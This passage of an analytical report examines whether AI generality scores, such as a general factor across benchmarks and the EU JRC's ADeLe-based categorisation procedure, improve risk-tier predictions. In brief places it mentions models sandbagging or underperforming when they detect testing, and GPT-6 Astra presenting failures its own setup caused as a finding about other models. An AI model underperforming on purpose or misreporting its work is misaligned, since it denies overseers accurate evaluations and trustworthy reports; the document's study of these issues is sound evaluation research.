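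The printed eigenvalues can't all be right, because the eigenvalues for four tests add up to 4. If the first component explains 64% of the variance, its eigenvalue is 2.56, which leaves 1.44 for the rest, so the second can't be 1.88. The printed values are too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models, probably because the calculation mixed two definitions of variance. The corrected figures for the two middle periods match the paper's appendix. With the correction, the second component passes the Kaiser criterion only in the last period.

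A more serious problem is that the last period contains only four models. In Krakauer's shuffling test on the seven models of the third period, 5% of shuffled tables had a first component that explained more than 64% of the variation. Chance has even more influence with four models, so the 64% in the last period is compatible with either no general factor or a strong one. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't run the test on that period and calls the second factor a descriptive observation. The rise from 79% to 92% is no more reliable, because it starts from three models.

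Krakauer has somewhat better evidence for a smaller decline. Across all five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation in the second period and 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He calls the difference real divergence between models. But if the correlation measured across seven models is 0.9, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.99. His tests confirm that each period has a general factor, but they don't test whether the two factors differ in strength. When he instead added the models one by one to a single pool, the first component on the four-benchmark set always explained at least 90% of the variation.

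Ceiling effects could also explain some of the decline. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models score close to full marks on a test, the small remaining differences are mostly noise, so correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before. Critics made a similar objection to Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Krakauer acknowledges that saturated tests are useless for factor analysis but still attributes the decline to specialisation.

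After he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that models make trade-offs, such as knowledge for coding ability. The subtraction itself produces most of this effect. Because the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above expectation on one benchmark has to be below it on others. The average correlation between five such sets of scores would be about −0.25 even without any trade-off.

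The exceptions were competition mathematics and graduate science, which still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming, at 0.53. With only 19 models, these pairs are weak evidence of narrower abilities beneath the general factor.

### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

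The difference matters for risk tiers because it determines whether the usual training methods could produce a model that is outstanding in one field and poor in all the others. Nobody could build such a model in the deep world, but in the contingent world a developer could do so at any time by spending the whole budget on one field. The general factor would then hold only as long as developers chose to improve everything.

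Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The narrower gap in 2026 doesn't settle the question, since Anthropic may have worked more on mathematics or its models' general ability may have caught up. The transfer experiments also had mixed results. Training in one domain improved performance in some others but not all, and the effect depended on the training method.

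A simpler explanation for the general factor is that later models are better at everything. Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks are inflated when the data cover many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer tested this by removing a straight-line time trend from each benchmark. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. Progress over time therefore inflates the factor but doesn't seem to create it. However, a straight line may remove too little of the trend, because general scores rose faster from mid-2024.

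Shared training data is harder to rule out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and a model that absorbs more of this text gains facts and methods useful on many tests. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar argument about people in 1916, showing that if each test draws on a large sample of small mental elements, and the samples overlap, scores will correlate even if no single ability exists. None of these studies compares models trained on deliberately different data, which would be the most direct test of this explanation.

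Epoch AI proposes another test. Evaluators could find a benchmark that measures something unusual and hasn't leaked into training data, then check whether scores on it correlate with general capability. However, it is hard to know what is unusual for a model when its developer doesn't disclose the training data.

### Is the factor just model size?

Kearns (2025) offers a further explanation in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford. Construct validity requires tests of the same ability to correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other abilities. If a mathematics test correlates as strongly with a geography quiz as with another mathematics test, there is little reason to say it measures mathematical ability in particular.

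Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 sets of language puzzles, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Parameter count predicted 47% of the variation in models' scores on this factor. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He concluded that the general factor was an illusion and actually reflected model size.

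His own results don't support that conclusion. He also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without model size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore split because of the curve, not size. Removing the effect of size from each score reduced the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as among human mental tests. Size alone also poorly predicted the highest scores on a set of puzzles that Kearns had held back, with an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.16 for his ability scores and 1.47 for principal components.

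Size is part of the explanation, as it also correlated with general scores in the two earlier studies, at 0.48 and 0.54. Kearns's more useful finding, which he doesn't emphasise, is that the number of factors can depend on how an analyst assumes scores rise with ability. A rule that relies on the first component, like the proposal in the EU to set a threshold with principal components, would need to fix that assumption in advance.

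The rule would also need to specify which systems belong in the sample, because these studies cover only language models that could take the tests. Suppose three models score (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) on two tests. The correlation is 1, but adding two specialists that score (5, 0) and (0, 5) changes it to −0.69. A chess engine or a protein predictor would have a similar effect if it could take the tests. A strong general factor among chatbots therefore doesn't imply that one number can describe AI systems as a whole. Epoch AI cautions that highly specialised models may score low on its index even if they are very capable in their own field.

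## Deciding whether a model is general-purpose

A general factor depends on which models are in the sample, so it is an awkward basis for a ruling about a single model. The most complete procedure proposed for regulators tests each model on its own. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure, which was designed for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. It gives a yes-or-no result on whether a model is general and competent enough to count as "general-purpose" under the EU AI Act.

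The study gives its authors' view, not that of the Commission, whose criterion relies on training compute. However, the Joint Research Centre (2025) reports that this study and five companion studies informed the Commission's guidelines for developers. Hernández-Orallo, one of the authors, also sits on the scientific panel of the EU AI Office.

Burden and colleagues wanted a procedure that follows the legal definition, is easy to apply and hard to manipulate, and stays usable for about two years. It has six steps:

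1. Define what is being tested.
2. Exclude models that cannot take instructions for varied tasks.
3. Test the remaining models in four domains of ability.
4. Find the level of difficulty at which each model succeeds half the time.
5. Convert the levels to a scale based on human performance.
6. Combine the four results into a decision.

The first step matters because a calculator or web search may affect what a model can do. The regulator has to decide which tools to allow and give every model the same ones. Testers also keep the model's settings fixed and don't help it during the test.

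Before anyone measures anything, the second step would remove models that can't be asked to do a different kind of task, such as AlphaFold and Stockfish, however skilled they are. Instructions can be spoken or given as a few examples, so a model doesn't have to read text to pass. The models that remain are mostly language models and similar models, which differ much less in breadth than the full set did.

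The four domains are attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They come from a list of 14 abilities inspired by CHC theory, and Burden and colleagues accept that a different selection may be defensible. A model that handles several kinds of input, such as text and speech, gets credit for the one it handles best.

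### From questions to ability levels

For the tests, Burden and colleagues recommend ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduced it. ADeLe has 18 scales, each for a demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A guide describes each level from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with three example questions per level.

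GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 public benchmarks on every scale. A puzzle about which conclusions follow from four statements might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other people's minds. To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions per scale and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their verdicts averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

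Rating individual questions avoids relying on benchmark labels, which can be misleading. In a 2026 note on the method, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities claimed for 14 benchmarks with those their questions demand. Nine of the benchmarks properly measured none of the abilities claimed for them.

To measure a model's quantitative reasoning, for example, a tester sorts the questions by how much of it they demand and calculates the model's success rate at each level. At level 3, the tester discards any question with another demand above 3, since the model might fail it for an unrelated reason. The tester then fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates, and the model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. The model's 18 abilities form its ability profile.

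Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the 3,785 relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues note that adding 500 copies of the level-5 questions would lower its average score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

This ability score is essentially the area under the difficulty curve, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call capability. Their generality score depends on how sharply the curve falls, which the JRC procedure doesn't use. Any measure of generality in the final result has to come from comparing the four domains.

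### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings predict which questions a model will get right. For each of 15 language models, they trained a simple statistical predictor on the demand ratings and the model's past results. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text, one based on numerical representations of its words and the other on a fine-tuned language model.

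The scores below are averages of AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
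| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings' advantage grows as the questions become less familiar, which is good evidence that they capture something real about difficulty. Later work has built on them, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), for instance, uses them to estimate, before a model answers, how likely it is to fail.

Some descriptions overstate these results. Burden and colleagues write that ADeLe "routinely" achieved an AUROC of 0.85 or higher. It did so for only five of the 15 models on familiar tasks, one on unfamiliar tasks, and none on unfamiliar benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This seems to be the AUROC for those two models on familiar tasks (0.88 and 0.87), which isn't the percentage of correct predictions. On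 unfamiliar tasks, the AUROCs were 0.85 and 0.84.

The predictors used all 18 ratings plus a measure of how easy each question is to guess. The results therefore support the detailed ratings but don't show that an average over four domains predicts anything.

### Combining the scores

Burden and colleagues consider two ways to turn the domain scores into a decision. A regulator can average the scores and set a threshold for the average, or set a threshold for each domain and count how many the model passes.

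They compare the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) with two averages that penalize low scores more, as Fourati's did. These are the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four scores) and the harmonic mean (4 divided by the sum of 1/score), which penalizes low scores the most. The table gives their results for eight of the 15 models.

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
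|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The choice of average hardly matters here. All three averages rank the 15 models in the same order, and the harmonic mean is never more than 0.14 below the arithmetic mean. Burden and colleagues attribute this to the models' balanced abilities and suggest using the arithmetic mean because it is simplest.

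But the arithmetic and harmonic means would be close even for a fairly unbalanced model. The gap between them is roughly the variance of the scores divided by their arithmetic mean. o1's gap of 0.14 and mean of 5.33 imply a variance of about 0.75, or a standard deviation of almost 0.9 levels. Domain scores of 6.6, 5.5, 5.0 and 4.2, for example, would produce almost exactly o1's averages. The highest and lowest of those scores are 2.4 levels apart, and each level is supposed to cut the number of people who can succeed by a factor of ten.

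The test may also make abilities look more balanced than they are. A question at level 3 for both logic and conceptualisation counts towards both curves, so a model that fails it scores lower in both domains. Demands for these two abilities often rise together in the ADeLe questions.

For these models, the combined score mostly tracks capability. It rises from 1.61 to 3.73 between the smallest and largest Llama models, and unevenness barely affects it. The Act requires competence as well as generality, so a combined score could still suit its purpose, but it doesn't measure generality separately.

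The rules differ more for very uneven models. In this invented example, the first three models have the same arithmetic mean, and the threshold is 4.0.

| Domain scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Three of four domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5: passes | 4.5: passes | 4.5: passes | Passes |
| 6, 6, 5, 1 | 4.5: passes | 3.7: fails | 2.6: fails | Passes |
| 7, 7, 2, 2 | 4.5: passes | 3.7: fails | 3.1: fails | Fails |
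| 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.3: fails | 2.8: fails | 2.3: fails | Passes |
| 3.9, 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 | 3.9: fails | 3.9: fails | 3.9: fails | Fails |

Counting domains comes closest to measuring breadth, because a very high score in one domain can't make up for failing another. The drawback, shown in the last two rows, is that a model with a serious gap qualifies, while a more even model that just misses the threshold in every domain does not.

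Burden and colleagues suggest passing three of four domains as one possible rule, since even the best models have occasional blind spots. However, their chart of pass rules counts six abilities, because it splits comprehension from expression and quantitative from logical reasoning, so it doesn't show which models the three-of-four rule would admit. A regulator would also have to decide whether a model that passes in comprehension but fails in expression has passed the domain that combines the two.

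### Does GPT-4o qualify?

Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to the authorities, but they write that 4.0 fits regulatory expectations well. They say that models people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, qualify at this threshold. Yet in their table, GPT-4o's three averages are 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84, all below 4.0. The chart they cite for GPT-4o varies the threshold in steps of 0.25, and the highest step these averages clear is 3.75.

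At a threshold of 4.0, the models that qualify are o1, o1-mini and two small models that DeepSeek distilled (trained on the output of its larger R1 model). One of the distilled models has only 14 billion parameters, while Llama-3.1-405B has almost 30 times as many and fails. Yet a recital in the Act suggests that a billion parameters can be enough for a model to count as general-purpose. GPT-4o could still pass the three-of-four rule, since its mean of 3.90 could come from three scores above 4.0 and one well below.

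The choice of domains probably helps the smaller model. GPT-4o answered 71.3% of all ADeLe questions correctly, and the 14-billion-parameter model 69.8%. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends mainly on its size, while training it to reason step by step improves logic and abstraction. The JRC procedure tests logic and abstraction but has no domain for knowledge, so it favours small reasoning models over large models with more knowledge.

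The study gives no margins of error for these scores, and GPT-4o misses the threshold by only 0.10. Before using such a small difference to decide a model's legal status, a regulator should repeat the test with different questions to see how much the score changes.

### What level 4 means for people

Levels on different scales are comparable only if they share a unit. ADeLe's unit is how rare it is for a person to succeed, but its definition varies. ADeLe's designers, Zhou and colleagues, treat a level-4 question as one that about one person in 1,000 can answer. The JRC study, by Burden and colleagues, would calibrate the scale so that one person in 10,000 can answer a level-4 question. Both are demanding standards for "competent".

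Burden and colleagues also mention a human-based score of 50% as a possible threshold. If that means the level at which half of people succeed, the threshold would be about 1.3 on the first definition and 0.3 on the second, and GPT-3.5 would easily pass both.

The scores in the table are uncalibrated. Calibrating the scales with human test results would settle the question. Burden and colleagues propose giving a few hundred questions per domain to paid volunteers, and expect dozens of answers per question to be enough for questions that one person in 10 or one in 100 can answer. That looks optimistic for the harder questions. If one person in 100 can answer a question, a group of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including anyone who can, so testers would have to pool results from many similar questions.

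Higher levels are much harder to calibrate. If one person in 100,000 can answer a question, testers would need about 300,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. Burden and colleagues suggest extending the trend from easier questions or recruiting experts. Extending the trend assumes that it continues where nobody has checked it. Recruiting experts can show that a question is solvable, but not how rare the ability is in the general population.

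Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried a cheaper method. They took questions from school and reasoning tests with known human success rates and asked language models to estimate the success rates for the world's population. They then calculated how much rarer success becomes with each ADeLe level, which is intended to be a factor of 10. The last column below applies their formulas to level 4.

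| Ability | Factor per level | People who would succeed at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17.2 | About 1 in 40,000 |
| Conceptualisation | 3.2 | About 1 in 60 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | About 1 in 27 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | About 1 in 21 |

If these estimates are even roughly right, a threshold of 4.0 is about 2,000 times as selective for attention as for comprehension. Averaging the four scores would then be like averaging lengths when some are in metres and others in feet. Counting the domains a model passes wouldn't help, because the same pass mark would be much stricter in some domains than in others.

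But the estimates are too uncertain to use as a correction. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues checked their method by predicting a full group's results from those of a subgroup. On a set of reasoning tests, the language models' predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while assuming that everyone performs like the subgroup was off by about 7. On an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren, the models were off by 12 to 16 points and the assumption by 13, so the models added little or nothing. For a group of countries that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt, the models' predictions had almost no correlation with the actual results.

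The choice of population also changes the standard. Burden and colleagues would match the volunteers' education to the subject. Romero and colleagues include everyone, even babies and people with cognitive decline, and acknowledge that this makes "human level" easier for an AI to reach.

### Staying below the threshold

Passing this test brings legal duties, so developers have a reason to fail it. Burden and colleagues warn that developers might exploit small changes near the threshold, and that a model might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform. They recommend controlled testing with restricted access to the questions, and checks that use rephrased questions.

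The combination rule affects how much a developer has to weaken a model before it no longer qualifies as general-purpose, for example when the model scores 5 in all four domains and the threshold is 4.0.

| Rule | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Reduce one domain from 5 to below 1 |
| Geometric mean | Reduce one domain from 5 to below 2.05 |
| Harmonic mean | Reduce one domain from 5 to below 2.5 |
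| Three of four domains | Reduce two domains from 5 to below 4 |
| All four domains | Reduce one domain from 5 to below 4 |

Burden and colleagues recommend the geometric or harmonic mean to regulators who want to be cautious about calling a model general-purpose. But the more heavily a rule penalizes weaknesses, the more easily a developer can avoid the label by deliberately making the model weak in one area. The all-four rule is the easiest to escape this way, since the developer could leave the model almost as useful as before. The arithmetic mean is the hardest to escape, but it barely reflects uneven performance.

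Newer models may also have seen the questions in training, since the benchmarks they come from were public by the end of 2024. The hardest levels have few questions. After filtering, only 19 level-5 questions remain for attention and one for verbal expression. Zhou and colleagues also add an artificial data point to every curve, which assumes that no model succeeds at level 20. Scores above 5, including o1's average, therefore depend partly on that assumption.

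Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of guides for levels 5 to 10, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since the first version. Today's leading models would almost certainly pass a threshold of 4.0, so the shortage of hard questions matters little for that threshold, but it would matter if a regulator used the same scores to decide which of those models belong in a higher tier.

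## Testing whether generality adds information

A generality score belongs in a risk tier only if adding it to a capability score improves prediction. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) traces this criterion to Sechrest (1963).

To test whether generality adds information beyond capability, researchers measure capability, generality and a harm-related outcome for the same models, and check how strongly capability and generality are correlated. They then predict the outcome from capability alone and from both scores, and compare the errors on models that they didn't use to fit the predictions. They leave these models out because adding a predictor never worsens the fit on the models used for fitting, even if the predictor is random noise.

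A quicker version uses the partial correlation, which is the correlation between generality and the outcome after subtracting what capability explains of each:

partial correlation = (r_GY − r_CY × r_GC) / √[(1 − r_CY²)(1 − r_GC²)]

Suppose generality and capability each correlate at 0.6 with harm, and at 0.9 with each other. The partial correlation between generality and harm, controlling for capability, is (0.6 − 0.54)/√(0.64 × 0.19), or about 0.17. Capability alone explains 36% of the variation in harm, and adding generality raises this to only 38%, even though generality alone also explains 36%.

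### High averages force evenness

Some generality scores depend on how much a model's results vary between domains. If results are scored from 0 to 1, a model with average score m can't have a standard deviation above √[m(1 − m)].

| Average score | Largest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 |

A model reaches the limit only if every domain score is 0 or 1. With ten domains and an average of 0.95, the most uneven profile has nine perfect scores and one score of 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of just 0.15.

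Unevenness therefore has to shrink as models approach perfect scores. Suppose an older model averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and a newer one averages 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Each standard deviation is about a third of the largest possible for that model's average, even though the newer model looks twice as even. If generality is defined as a low standard deviation, it will rise with capability near the top of the scale regardless of how the models change.

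Dividing by the maximum is one correction, and comparing failure rates is another. A model that scores 99% in law and 90% in medicine fails ten times as often in medicine, although the scores are only nine points apart. Harder tests are better than either correction, since the last few errors on an easy test may be flaws in the questions. Zhu cites an audit by Akhtar and colleagues that found nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning they no longer separated the best models.

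### Correlated scores need many models

When two predictors have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At r = 0.95 the factor is 10.3, so the margin of error is about 3.2 times as wide, and researchers need roughly ten times as many models for the same precision.

The correlation between two measures of *capability* is a useful baseline for judging a generality score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compared the Epoch Capabilities Index with Chatbot Arena, which rates models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and found a correlation of 0.934 across 53 models. A generality score that tracks capability that closely is hard to tell from a second capability score. The 2021 difficulty-curve studies mostly found correlations near zero between generality and capability, but their generality metric doesn't count domains.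 In the EU study, averages that penalised unevenness hardly differed from the ordinary average, so it would be hard to separate their effects in a prediction that used both.

There aren't enough frontier models to overcome it by force of numbers. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.17 with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 260 independent models. With about 20, the smallest effect that researchers could reliably detect is about 0.62, according to Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*

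Correlations across a small number of models can be unreliable. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety scores across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even the 18-model result was unstable, since dropping a single developer's models could move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

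### The closest published test

Zhu's study comes closest to the full test, although its outcome is performance at work rather than harm. Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, in which 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variation. The economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own.

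Zhu then held back one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, once using a single general factor and once using three factors. The average squared error was 0.037 lower with three factors (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Since Zhu rescaled each benchmark to a variance of 1, this is about 4% of the variation in scores.

This is good evidence that a single number leaves out some information, but the gain is small and depends on the method. The gain appeared with linear prediction, which fitted best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees. The 96 configurations include fewer than 96 independent cases because some are the same model at different reasoning settings. When Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Zhu acknowledges that holding back all four at once would have been a stricter test.

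Zhu's finding supports keeping separate domain scores, but it doesn't show that a single measure of breadth would have helped. Zhu's three factors describe which abilities a model has, while a generality score describes how many it has or how even they are. Suppose one model scores 90% in coding and 50% in biology, and another scores the reverse. Their averages and unevenness are identical, so a generality score would treat them alike, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks would need to tell them apart.

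### Uneven results among leading models

Epoch AI tested leading models on its own staff's work, which shows directly what an index can miss. In the October 2026 round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) graded six models on 11 tasks, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research, by the standards they would apply to employees. The output of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the items on the graders' checklists.

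A 65% score still counted as a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

A later round tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two that topped Epoch AI's index. A leading general score therefore doesn't guarantee acceptable work. But one research organisation's work covers few fields, so these results are weak evidence about how broad the models are.

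A single model's performance can be uneven across fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 work tasks in 11 domains, including cybersecurity, biology, law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar weakness. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software version. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower on the general index (164) but higher on the software version (167).

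On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart, so Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software is sizeable. Gaps of two or three points deserve less weight. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1's general score at 166, two points above Lee's figure.

Leading models differ widely on freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often human judges rated an AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's, on projects such as architecture, animation and audio. Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark launched. These scores are all too low for a ceiling effect to make them similar, but the three models also differ in general capability, which could explain some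 of the spread.

It isn't clear whether profiles are becoming more even. Krakauer's falling variance share hinted at growing differences between models, but the samples were very small. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) set the model problems in programming, business and literature, and found that its main weaknesses were no longer simple errors. Its first version of a poetry course, for example, was accurate but joyless, and the model didn't identify the problem. This is one experienced user's impression, and it concerns taste, which few benchmarks measure. To settle this, someone would have to test several generations of models on the same domains, using tests that none of them had nearly mastered.

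### What general capability predicts about harm

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that apparent progress on safety could be hard to separate from general capability. Later studies let us distinguish whether a model *can* do something dangerous from whether it *will*.

A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks seems to follow its general capability fairly closely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites evidence from Folkerts and colleagues that the probability of success rises log-linearly with capability (in a straight line when one of the two is on a logarithmic scale). Mantell and Stewart report that on Epoch AI's separate cyber score, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) matches the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. Comparing that lag with the lag on the general index would be a simple way to look for differences in cyber ability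 that general capability doesn't explain.

Results in biology are less regular. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that models give users large gains in information, substantial gains in design, and low and uncertain gains across the whole chain of steps needed to cause harm. The gains across the whole chain haven't risen steadily from one model to the next. Some of this irregularity may come from the tests, since a model may underperform when it detects that it is being tested.

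General scientific knowledge can also be a poor guide to dangerous knowledge. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing chemical and biological hazards, reports that Claude 3 Haiku scored 16.8 points lower and Kimi K3 14.8 points lower on a subset of 138 questions than on the full set. *FUSE* concludes that general proficiency makes a model's operational knowledge look greater than it is unless testers separate the questions by how specific they are to a hazard.

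*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It found the most worrying uplift (improvement in what users could do with a model's help) in the radiological domain. In chemistry it found no scientific uplift, though help with revising operational plans came close to its threshold. It argues that general benchmarks alone can't predict such differences. This is true within one model, because a single score doesn't vary by domain. Testing whether a general score ranks different models correctly on each hazard would require data from many models.

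*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested 32 models on how often the biological sequences they generated passed checks for hazardous function. This rate had almost no correlation with how often models refused requests (−0.05), but a correlation of 0.82 with how often they generated valid sequences, both before and after controlling for refusals. The 0.82 is probably somewhat inflated, because invalid sequences presumably fail the hazard checks too. Generating valid sequences is also a skill in the same narrow domain, so the result favours basing tiers on relevant capability rather than on a general index or breadth.

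Refusals were still informative at the extreme. Every model that refused more than 90% of requests had a hazard rate of 1.1% or less.

Whether a model *will* do harm is much less closely correlated with general capability. Wang and colleagues measured capability as the average of two knowledge tests and correlated it with three outcomes, then added more models for two of those outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation with capability, original models | With more models |
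|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks with tools | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safeguards) | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

Of the three outcomes, the first is the closest to an evaluation of autonomy, although serving retail customers is very different from acting independently in the world. The other two correlations changed considerably with the sample, but both changes could be due to chance. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a similarly weak correlation, about 0.10, between models' Arena ratings and their safety in agent tests.

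Capability therefore leaves much for a second measure to explain, and Wang and colleagues show that one can explain some of it. After they controlled for capability, AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, had a partial correlation of 0.72 with resisting jailbreaks. This isn't surprising, since both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but it shows that even a sample of 19 models can reveal a measure that adds information beyond capability. Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability differed in safety between developers. Developers' training choices may explain much of what capability doesn't, which would leave less for breadth to explain.

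### Data for the full test

No published study appears to have run the full test, which requires a generality score, a capability score and a harm-related outcome for the same models. The outcome is the hardest of these to obtain. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to Epoch AI data in which cyber incidents stayed flat after the release of Fable 5. Such a count can show whether total harm changed, but investigators can't link incidents to individual models unless they know which model each attacker used.

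Controlled trials could supply an outcome for each model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends separate measurements for finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, carrying out physical work and recovering from failure. It also recommends separate results for users with different levels of expertise, since a lone novice and a well-equipped group gain different things from the same model. Testers would have to run each model with and without its safeguards to separate the model's ability from the safeguards' effect.

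A generality score should be tested against more than one baseline. A general index is the obvious one, but the evidence from biology suggests that a score in the relevant domain would be harder to improve on. Researchers should also try adding a second general index in place of the generality score, because two noisy measures of the same thing usually predict better than one. Suppose that true capability correlates at 0.7 with harm and accounts for 80% of the variance in both a capability score and a supposed generality score, and that the rest of each score is independent noise. The generality score contains no information about breadth, yet its partial correlation with harm, controlling for the capability score, is 0.27. If a second index improves predictions as much as the generality score does, the improvement is no evidence that breadth matters.

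The sample also needs models that break the usual pattern, like the hypothetical model E, which was highly capable at only two kinds of task. Developers rarely release such models, but a laboratory could make them by training copies of one base model on different mixtures of tasks, some from a single field and others from many. If this lowered the correlation between generality and capability from 0.95 to 0.3, the variance factor would fall from 10.3 to 1.1. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 would then take about 85 models, which is feasible if they are small. The results might not apply to frontier systems, and copies of one base model would reveal little about differences between developers.

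Researchers would need to choose the generality formula, the domains and how much improvement counts before they see the outcomes. Otherwise they could try dozens of formulas and report the one that happened to work. They should also test whether breadth matters more at high capability than at low capability, because a simple sum of the two scores would not show that. They should then check whether the better predictions move any model into a different tier. If none moves, the regulator can save the cost of the second score.

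## How generality affects risk

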